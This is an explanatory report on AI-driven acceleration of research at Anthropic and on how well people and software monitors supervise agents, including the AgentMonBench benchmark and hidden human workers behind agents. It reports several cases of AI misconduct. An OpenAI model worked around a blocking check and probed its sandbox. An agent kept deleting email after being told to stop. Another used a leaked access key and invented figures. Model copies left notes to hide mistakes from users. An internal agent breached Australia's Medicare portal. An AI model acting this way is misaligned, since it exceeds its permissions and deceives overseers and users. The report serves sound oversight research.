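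The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

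Showing that progress sped up is also easier than showing why. In its July note on the expenditure horizon, METR (2026) pointed out that anyone crediting progress to AI must estimate what human work and training compute contributed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is therefore the least certain of its main numbers.

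The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

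The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported in April is hard to take literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it could mean that the company would do equally well if it lost all its AI but every technical employee got four hours' work done in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely. People may instead be thinking of how long today's output would take by hand, including the many charts and side experiments they would never have bothered with before.

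Company staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR's conclusion in similar terms in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

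Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and a table in the report lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

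McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risks METR worries about. Naam called the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. The redactions are an especially serious problem for anyone trying to measure how much humans contribute. That would require the internal documents on autonomous research contributions and the data attributing progress to particular employees, which METR had access to.

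Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. The public statement was accurate, but most readers would have taken it to mean a speed-up well below twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

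### How research can double in speed while people direct it

It may seem that if AI has doubled the pace of research, it must be doing the research by itself. A simple formula, which engineers call Amdahl's law, shows why it needn't be. Suppose agents help with a share f of the work and make that part s times faster. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents make 60% of the work six times faster and people do the other 40% at the same speed as before, the work as a whole goes twice as fast (1/(0.4 + 0.1) = 2). The 40% could include choosing the experiments, judging the results and deciding what goes into the next model, in which case people would still direct everything at the doubled speed.

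By the same formula, the polls' claim is much stronger. For the whole company to go 12 times as fast, agents would have to take over at least 92% of the work, even if they did it instantly. Automation can also spread without much effect on the total. If agents did a fifth of the work instantly, research would go only 1.25 times as fast. This is consistent with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which reports that some components of AI research are becoming automated with humans still involved, but that there is no significant acceleration from end to end.

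The formula simplifies real research. Research also needs computing power, which OpenAI expects to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. Agents may also let researchers try experiments they would otherwise have skipped, which changes the work itself as well as its speed. One part of the work can also speed up much more than the rest. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as before, mostly by directing and reviewing Claude, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

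The human part also limits the speedup. As long as people do 40% of the work, even infinitely fast agents could make the whole process only 2.5 times as fast. To go beyond that, a company has to let agents do some of the choosing and judging, or have people spend less time on it. OpenAI is working toward letting agents do more, and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People may also end up spending less time on choosing and judging without anyone deciding that they should. By mid-October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were at times running at least 16 agents at once, and nobody can read the work of 16 agents as closely as the work of one.

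## Whether people who supervise agents catch their mistakes

Someone running 16 agents has to choose what to look at. Operators supervise agents in four main ways, which they often combine. They can approve each action in advance, watch the agent as it works, review the finished result, or wait for an alert that something looks wrong, which is a form of escalation.

| Form of supervision | What it catches best | Main cost | How it fails |
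|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A plainly harmful action, before it takes effect | The agent waits while a person reads every request | People approve out of habit, or steps that look harmless add up to harm |
| Live monitoring | An agent going wrong over several steps | Someone's attention for the whole run | The watcher looks away, or sees the problem but can't stop it |
| Review of finished work | Faults in the result | Time after the run, sometimes hours | The damage has already happened, or the result doesn't reveal how the agent got there |
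| Escalation on a trigger | Problems of a kind that somebody anticipated | Building the trigger and dealing with false alarms | The trigger stays silent, or the alert reaches nobody in time |

People who supervise agents notice when they have to wait or read, but they usually don't know when they have missed a harmful action.

### What a tiring reviewer lets through

In a hypothetical run of 200 actions, 2 are harmful, and a person has to approve every action. If the person catches 70% of harmful actions, they miss an average of 0.6 per run. The chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

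That assumes steady attention. Suppose instead that the catch rate starts at 70% and falls evenly to 30% by the last action:

| Reviewer's attention | Average catch rate | Harmful actions missed | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70% | 0.6 | 51% |
| Falling, harmful actions anywhere in the run | 50% | 1.0 | 75% |
| Falling, both harmful actions among the last 50 | 35% | 1.3 | 88% |

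The last row may be the most realistic for some work, because an agent that reads files before editing them makes its riskier changes later, when the reviewer is already tired. If a break halfway through restored the catch rate to 70%, the average number of mistakes missed in the second row would fall from 1.0 to 0.8.

We can't infer the share of mistakes people catch from the share of requests they approve. If 99% of an agent's requests are fine, someone who approves everything without reading it will be right 99% of the time. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, which is what we would expect from careful people supervising a good agent, but also from people who don't read the requests.

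Even a reviewer who never tires can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. An automated check blocked its first attempt, but it kept trying. OpenAI argues that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome. The model's messages to its user also disclosed that it was working around the check, so anyone reading the whole session could have seen this. OpenAI noticed this and other failures during limited, monitored use, and paused access to the model.

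### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about the situation when they have to take over. The operator is most needed in rare, difficult cases, which automation has left them least prepared to handle.

Later research found that people accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias) and relax their checks on a system that usually works (complacency). In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris wrote about the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who only watch a process lose track of it and perform worse when they have to step in.

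*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that all this applies to AI agents. (Mitchell and Ghosh also worked on the 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents.) Supervising an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. But agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and users have their own work to finish, so they fall back on quick judgements. Users also lose practice because the agent does the work that used to maintain their skills. As a result, people become worse at finding mistakes while agents take on more of the work.

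The paper, published in August, also describes a feedback loop that could arise without any developer intending it. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries, training on those approvals will produce more of them, and the next mistake will be harder to spot.

There is still little evidence on whether people catch language-model agents' mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite developers' accounts of how tedious checking becomes, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model.

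The developers' shortcuts and boredom show inattention, which rest or a better interface might fix. The essay result concerns writing rather than supervision, and weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean a lost skill. Lasting damage is plausible, since the paper also cites studies in which people's skills faded with sustained AI use. To establish it for agents, researchers would need to test the same supervisors before and after months of the work. For now, there is much better evidence that people overlook agents' mistakes than that supervising agents erodes their ability to find them.

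The first of three objections to the paper by Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while a user has to follow an agent's plan as it unfolds and authorise its actions. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than less experienced ones, but this supports the objection only weakly because people mostly interrupt to steer the work.

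The second objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but notes that an explanation helps only if someone reads it critically, and that a wrong one can increase misplaced trust.

The third objection is that better-aligned models won't need such close supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this, and that training on human ratings won't fix the problem if the raters' attention has slipped too. The objection is stronger than they allow. In the example of 200 actions, cutting the harmful actions from two to one reduces the average number missed from 0.6 to 0.3. To achieve the same reduction without a safer agent, the reviewer would have to catch 85% of harmful actions instead of 70%. A safer agent can therefore make up for a good deal of human inattention, although the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot.

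The paper's proposed remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's. Another is to plant known errors, called canaries, in the agent's work. A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 canaries has a measured catch rate of 70%, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. An operator who claims that people check an agent's work could publish this rate. The main drawbacks are that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may dislike tools that slow them down.

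### Seeing a mistake without being able to stop it

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, asked an agent to sort her overfull inbox and told it to confirm before acting. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents. According to PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*, she watched it quickly deleting her email and couldn't stop it from her phone. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that the agent ignored her repeated commands to stop, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

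Yue was the only person watching, and she noticed the problem as it happened. She thinks the size of the inbox triggered compaction, in which the scaffold shortens a long conversation, and that this removed her instruction. The story relies on her own account, and reports differ on how much damage the agent did. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete emails.

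Her instruction to confirm was text in a conversation, not a permission setting that the scaffold enforced. Sending another message was also an unreliable way to stop the agent. A dependable stop button has to act on the software that runs the agent and work from wherever the person is.

Even a quick response can come too late to undo an agent's mistake. In one evaluation, OpenAI had its long-running model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, then followed the contest's instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later records cite it. Publishing the method did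 little harm, but if the model had published a customer's data, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

### What finished work doesn't reveal

People who review an agent's work only after it finishes don't have to watch the run, but they may have to reconstruct what happened. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents daily or almost daily, on runs lasting from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All of them had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why, and most of them typically spent an hour or more making sense of its output.

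The paper gives the example of a researcher who returns in the morning to 46 experiments and 166 reports. Overnight, the agent has narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring threshold that discards partly correct answers. Both choices affect the findings, but someone who reads only the conclusions may not know to ask about them.

Suh and colleagues built a tool, also called Atlas, that displays a run as a tree of the options an agent pursued and those it set aside. The 14 researchers who tested it said they understood the agent's decisions better with Atlas than with an ordinary chat workspace, and that the job was less demanding. Because these are self-ratings, they are only weak evidence that the tool would help people find more errors.

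Supervisors who check only whether an agent's answer is correct can also miss an unauthorised action. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes six incidents that OpenAI published in September. In one, a user asked an unreleased model for the names of lakes above a certain size. The model worked out the right answer with code, but its instructions called for a citation from the web, so it uploaded its own file to the internet without asking so that it could cite it.

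In another incident, the model was asked about earnings figures in a California county. It found an exposed access key online and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made some up and presented them as coming from the requested source. A reviewer who looked up the source could have caught the invented figures, but not the use of the key. In a third case, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model left themselves notes with instructions to hide mistakes from the user.

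These incidents largely emerged while OpenAI was developing and testing its systems, according to Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that the lakes and earnings cases were discovered on 25 May and the concealment notes on 9 July. The public learned of all three on 16 September. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI cautioned that the reports are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

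### AgentMonBench

If people can't read everything an agent did, software might be able to point them to the decisions worth checking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with AgentMonBench, a benchmark of 300 software-engineering examples. The monitors tested are AI models, so the results don't measure how well people find mistakes themselves.

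The benchmark has three parts of 100 examples each:

- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a project's instructions but leaves the code alone. The monitor has to find choices in the code that the instructions no longer settle, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap** leaves the instructions alone but changes five behaviours in the code. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might accept answers with a similar meaning. The monitor has to find the changes, although the code still passes all its existing tests.
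- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of developers' logs described earlier. Each session stops just before the user objected to something the agent had decided, and the monitor has to identify that decision.

Two human reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the reference answers for each part. Sun and colleagues then tested eight models, first on the raw material and then with a method called an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. This method uses ordinary software to group each action with the request behind it and its result, link related activities, and keep pointers to the original text. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the lowest and highest model scores.

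| Part | What the score measures | Raw material | Organised material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identifying the missing requirements | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Understanding what changed | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.61 |

When given the raw sessions, even the best software monitors failed to cite any of the right evidence in 45 of the 100 FeedbackTrace examples. They did worse on longer sessions. Averaged over three of the models, the share of sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest.

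Current monitors can probably do better, because Sun and colleagues ran the models with extended reasoning off or set to low, and stronger models are now available. However, FeedbackTrace contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, and those that nobody noticed may be harder to find. SilentSwap partly addresses this limitation, because the researchers planted the changes. All 500 changes passed the code's tests, which shows the danger of trusting code because it passes its tests.

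Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex as a reviewer and tried it on five research tasks based on real problems. Codex alone did not tell the user about the key problem in any of the tasks, but with the reviewer it disclosed the problem in all five. In one, an apparent improvement came from training on data meant for checking the result. Five tasks built around known problems can show that the method can work, but not how often it would.

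### Waiting for an alert

Escalation saves a reviewer's attention by sending them only a few of an agent's actions. The overall catch rate is the share of harmful actions the trigger flags multiplied by the share of those the reviewer catches. Suppose a trigger flags 20 of the 200 actions in the invented run, and the reviewer, with less to read, catches 90% of the harmful ones among them. If the trigger flags 80% of the harmful actions, the overall catch rate is 72%, and the trigger and reviewer together miss an average of 0.56 harmful actions, slightly fewer than the steady reviewer who read all 200. If the trigger flags only half of the harmful actions, they miss an average of 1.1, more than the tiring reviewer.

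When OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it added a monitor that follows each run from start to finish and can pause it to ask the user to look. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. They caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the replay is weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure. The first version of the monitor also interrupted too often, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

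OpenAI uses a separate monitor to review coding agents across the company. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the monitor has covered tens of millions of sessions, flags problems within 30 minutes, and found every incident that staff had reported, plus others they had missed. That is a good result, though the comparison can't reveal problems that both staff and the monitor missed. Thirty minutes is fast enough to correct faulty code before anyone uses it, but it would have been far too late to protect Yue's inbox.

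The breach of an Australian government website shows how slow escalation can be. OpenAI assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

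Apparently nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that the portal held aggregate statistics and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The Australian government is investigating why its own systems missed the intrusion. OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the breach. It took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. A better monitor could have shortened the first delay, but people already knew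 about the breach during the second.

In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Global News adds that OpenAI acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders had made them public. So when an operator says it knows of no problems with an agent, it matters how recently and how thoroughly anyone has checked.

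### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

The 2026 Singapore Consensus proposes requiring less human approval as an agent builds a record of reliability. People would still decide at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Monitoring and batch reviews of work would cover the rest. This fits the arithmetic above, since someone judging 20 requests will probably read them more carefully than someone judging 200.

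Reliability on one task may not carry over to another. Yue had followed much the same approach, trying her agent on a small test inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust, before giving it the real one. If she is right about the cause, the failure depended on the amount of email, so no number of successes on the small inbox would have revealed it. An agent's past record can be just as misleading after a change to its model or scaffold.

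The record also has to be long. An agent that does harm in 1% of its actions has about a 13% chance of completing 200 actions without doing harm (0.99²⁰⁰). To be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below one in a thousand, an operator needs about 3,000 consecutive harmless actions, all similar to the work ahead.

The most serious problem is that the record contains only the mistakes somebody noticed. If reviewers catch half of an agent's harmful actions, the agent looks twice as safe as it is. If their catch rate falls from 70% to 30% as they tire or grow used to the agent, the harm they report falls by more than half even though the agent hasn't changed. An operator who followed the Singapore proposal using these figures would relax approval requirements because the reviewers had become less attentive. The reviewers would then have fewer actions to review and get less practice, which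 is the irony Bainbridge described.

Operators can reduce this risk by measuring the share of planted errors that are caught and by continuing to check a random sample of actions in full after they relax approval. They can also keep requiring approval for irreversible actions, however good the agent's record. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, so at that rate a run of 200 actions would produce one or two approval requests. But the scaffold would have to recognise those actions reliably, and the command alone doesn't always show whether an action can be undone.

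## How to find the people behind agents presented as working alone

An operator who supervises an agent knows it exists and can check what it did, but customers and readers usually have to take somebody's word for it. In September 2026 some Meta employees asked the company's agent to phone a business for them, and at least one tester learned only afterwards that a person had made the call. In other cases a real agent posts under its own name, but a hidden person tells it what to say.

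The evidence also depends on how people are involved. A company that pays workers to do an agent's job has contracts, invoices and task logs, but someone who types a sentence to an agent may leave no trace outside a private conversation. Outsiders then have to rely on the agent's public posts.

### The people who made Muse's phone calls

Meta's Muse is a personal agent that can send email, shop and book travel for its user. On 16 September, Meta staff announced on X that they were expanding a test in which Muse phoned US businesses, for example to book a haircut. Six days later, Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that Meta had told employees it had added a "human agent layer", so Muse could hand a request to a trained person, who would place the call.

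*Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report reprinted by The Business Times, says that Meta switched the concierge on for half of its employees. Calls made by the AI had been running into trouble. One employee said that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that the caller was AI. A Meta vice-president wrote that human callers could bring the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests. She said the rate for AI callers was lower but gave no figure.

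Many of the objections inside Meta concerned privacy. One tester had shared information assuming that only software would handle it. Another employee read the transcript of a call about his cable bill and found that the caller had made a racist reference. The vice-president conceded that Meta should have properly disclosed the human callers before it started, and said it had withdrawn the feature for now. A spokesperson said Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosures.

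This was an internal test, and neither report shows that contractors made calls for the public. Koebler says it is unclear how often a call went to a person. So the case isn't evidence that humans were secretly behind the version of Muse that the public downloaded.

It does illustrate how little a success rate reveals about who did the work. Suppose the software completes a share a of calls and passes every failure to people, who complete a share h of the calls they receive. Then:

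product's success rate = a + (1 − a)h

If people take over every call the software can't complete, and succeed on 95% of them, the product succeeds 95% of the time when the software completes no calls and 98% of the time when it completes 60%. A customer would barely notice the difference, though people handle every call in the first case and only 40% in the second.

### Human help, disclosed and undisclosed

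About a decade ago, Meta, then called Facebook, tried out an assistant called M in Messenger. According to The Business Times, media outlets later estimated that people carried out around 70% of M's tasks.

Google's Duplex, which phoned restaurants to make reservations, is better documented. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* collects the figures from 2019. About a quarter of calls began with a human caller, and 15% of the calls the AI began needed human help. People therefore took part in about 36% of calls (25% plus 15% of the other 75%). Google's research paper had described human operators as part of the design, to rescue failing calls and to supervise the system while it learned a new kind of task.

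Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a shopping agent in 2024 and acknowledged that people gave it "occasional support", but did not say how often. When the news site TechCrunch used it to buy toothpaste, one attempt failed after three hours because the item was out of stock, and another took eight hours.

Other companies advertise their human workers. Fast Company's *Duckbill blends AI and human intelligence for personal assistant service* quotes the chief executive of Duckbill, an assistant service, as saying that customers dealt entirely with real people, who used a language model to work faster. Duckbill has since opened its network of workers to other developers' software, according to Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site retelling a CNBC report. Dazzle, run by the former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer, pays people to check its AI's recommendations. One customer wanted a broken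 window repaired and a glass top for a table, and the AI began to work out whether the tabletop would fit the window. A worker noticed and took over. Wajo, a third start-up, uses people to make phone calls and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Nate had raised more than $40 million on the promise that its AI could complete purchases on almost any shopping site. Prosecutors allege that Nate automated effectively none of the purchases and that contractors, many of them in the Philippines, made them by hand.

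Duckbill may at first have relied on people just as heavily. Saniger is charged over what he told investors, not over using human workers, and customers may be happy with a service that is open about using people. But anyone who cites such a product as evidence of what agents can do needs to know how much of the work people do, even if the company has been honest.

### Records that can reveal hidden workers

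Prosecutors can demand a company's internal records. Customers, investors and journalists have to ask for them or find other signs.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Log of who carried out each step | Tasks that a person completed or rescued | The company decides what counts as a rescue |
| Contracts and invoices from call centres | Paid workers, and roughly how many hours they work | The same workers may also label data or handle complaints |
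| Recordings and transcripts | A human voice, or a slip that software would be unlikely to make | A transcript may not identify the speaker |
| Privacy terms | Permission for contractors to see users' requests | Companies often reserve rights that they seldom use |
| Completion times | Delays at night, or queues when many people ask at once | A slow website or an empty warehouse also causes delays |

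The log is the best of these because it connects workers to particular tasks. A company can also publish an automation rate, but as with the hackers' campaign, the figure depends on what the company counts. Google could truthfully have said in 2019 that AI began 75% of Duplex calls, or that AI handled 64% from start to finish.

An outside tester could submit a hundred tasks at different hours, some of them at the same time, and compare the results with the company's log. Software can handle a sudden rush at three in the morning much more easily than a small team can. But the test wouldn't catch a company with night shifts in several countries, so it is better for raising suspicion of hidden workers than for ruling them out.

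A solved CAPTCHA does not show whether a person or an agent solved it. An agent company can pay a worker to solve one, and *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) cites recent evaluations in which language-model agents solved every variation tested.

### How Moltbook works

People who speak through an agent are harder to find. The best-studied example is Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. Within days, its agents were debating their own consciousness, announcing a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and posting manifestos against humanity. Many people took these posts as a sign of what machines do without human direction.

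Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind the inbox accident described earlier. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, explain how one joins:

1. The owner installs a file of instructions from Moltbook.
2. The agent registers, and a person confirms ownership by email and with a post on X.
3. The file tells the agent to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a timer that wakes it at set intervals.
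4. At each check, the agent downloads a list of steps from Moltbook and follows it. It reads the feed, perhaps comments, perhaps writes a post, and stops until the next check.

An owner can influence an agent's behavior without being present. OpenClaw keeps the agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, and other files hold its schedule and memory. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that these human-written files can set what an agent believes, how it talks and which subjects it takes up, although some owners specify much less than others. An owner can also message the agent and tell it to post something.

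Moltbook's staff influence every agent at once through the list of steps. Much of what looked like spontaneous social life was agents following a document that people could edit. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the instructions with what agents did before and after each change. Around 1 March, a new version included an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect while it was in a reference file, but upvotes on comments rose somewhat once it became a step on the list.

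For the first few days, people could post without an agent because a security flaw exposed the keys to about 1.5 million accounts, and anyone with a key could write under that agent's name. The best-known ownership figure comes from the same leak. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's finding that about 17,000 people owned those accounts, an average of 88 each.

That average is weak evidence of who wrote the posts. Anyone could register accounts in bulk with a simple program, and only about 56,000 accounts posted anything in the first two weeks. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of activity on the forum, links 2,328 agents to the X account of Moltbook's creator, but no more than four to any other X account. It attributes the creator's large number to maintenance and testing. Most of the 1.5 million accounts were probably empty registrations, and the typical active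 agent probably had an owner with few other agents.

### Measuring the gaps between posts

Li tried to separate agents that posted by themselves from agents that people prompted. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, Li reasoned, while a person who tells it to post will do so at odd moments. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

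CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

For example, an account with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours between posts has a mean gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 0.63 hours, so its coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0.16. A second account, with gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.8 hours, has a mean of 5 hours and a standard deviation of 5.54 hours, so its CoV is 1.11. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an account that posts every half hour with one that posts twice a day.

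Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation and one above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. The study covers posts up to 10 February and uses only accounts with at least five:

| CoV | Li's category | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
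| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Of the accounts Li could classify, 15.3% look autonomous and 54.8% look human-prompted. Li could not classify the other 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, because they had posted too seldom.

Li then looked for the first account to mention each of six subjects that had gone viral, and found that none of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion began with irregular accounts, and hostility to humans began with a mixed one. The first accounts to mention a secret language and to use the phrase "my human" had too few posts to classify, and "my human" was already in Moltbook's own instructions.

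This last result is weak evidence. Li could classify only four of the six originators, and 84.7% of all classifiable accounts fall outside the autonomous categories. If the four were drawn at random from those accounts, there would be a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none would look autonomous.

The search also found whoever first used certain keywords, who may not have written the posts that people later shared. For consciousness, the first post to use them discussed "error correction" in several fields. This is probably the post Lewis lists as "Error Correction is Everywhere", by an agent called Dominus. On the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, too fast for a person to have typed it. The two findings could both be right, because Li measured only posts and Lewis's evidence is about comments. A person may have prompted the posts while the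 software answered replies on its own.

### What the shutdown can and can't confirm

Li has no sample of posts known to come from people, so the method needs another check. Content and ownership offer little help because, over the full two weeks of data, both were almost unrelated to how regular an agent was. Cramér's V was 0.04 for each (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The link with ownership had looked stronger in the first ten days, when X accounts with no followers owned 18.3% of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the most irregular ones, as one might expect if people were using throwaway accounts to push their messages.

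Li's explanation is that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of human influence. That may be true, but it still leaves only one main piece of support for the idea that timing measures human prompting.

That support comes from the security shutdown, when Moltbook went offline on 31 January and reset every agent's login before reopening on 3 February. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after reopening, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-run agents came back first, and that the CoV had therefore identified them correctly.

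The 36.9% appears to come from an earlier version of the analysis, which covered fewer days and included accounts with only three posts. The overall figure in the full data is 54.8%. Using that figure reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33, which is still large.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself makes regular posting look irregular. It lasted about 68 hours by the times Li gives, although the paper repeatedly gives the figure as 44. An agent that posted exactly every four hours except during the shutdown, with 20 four-hour gaps and one 68-hour gap, would have a CoV of 1.93, near the top of the irregular range. With a 44-hour gap, its CoV would still be 1.44.

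Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. Without one, the gap left by the shutdown would tend to make any account that posted both before it and soon after it look irregular, whoever controlled the account. Accounts that joined later have no such gap. This could account for some or even all of the 33 points. Recalculating each account's CoV using only its posts from before the shutdown would show how much of the 33 points remains.

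Even a clean result would have a second explanation, because every agent needed a person to reconnect it, including those that ran entirely on a timer. Agents with attentive owners returned first, but an attentive owner can reconnect an agent within the hour and then leave it alone for a month. Li found that promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0% of the total after the restart, which fits this explanation because owners with something to sell had the most reason to hurry.

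Li also observes that anti-human posts became much rarer after the restart, and infers that people had been sustaining them. The drop is suggestive, but Moltbook's membership and instructions were changing during the same two weeks, and either change could have caused it.

### Irregular machines and regular people

Lewis writes that regular timing can settle whether an agent is working alone, but irregular timing is only evidence, because agents act off schedule for ordinary reasons. Someone may mention the agent, the software may retry a failed request, a laptop may go to sleep, or the owner may run out of paid usage. Agents may also check the forum and decide not to post.

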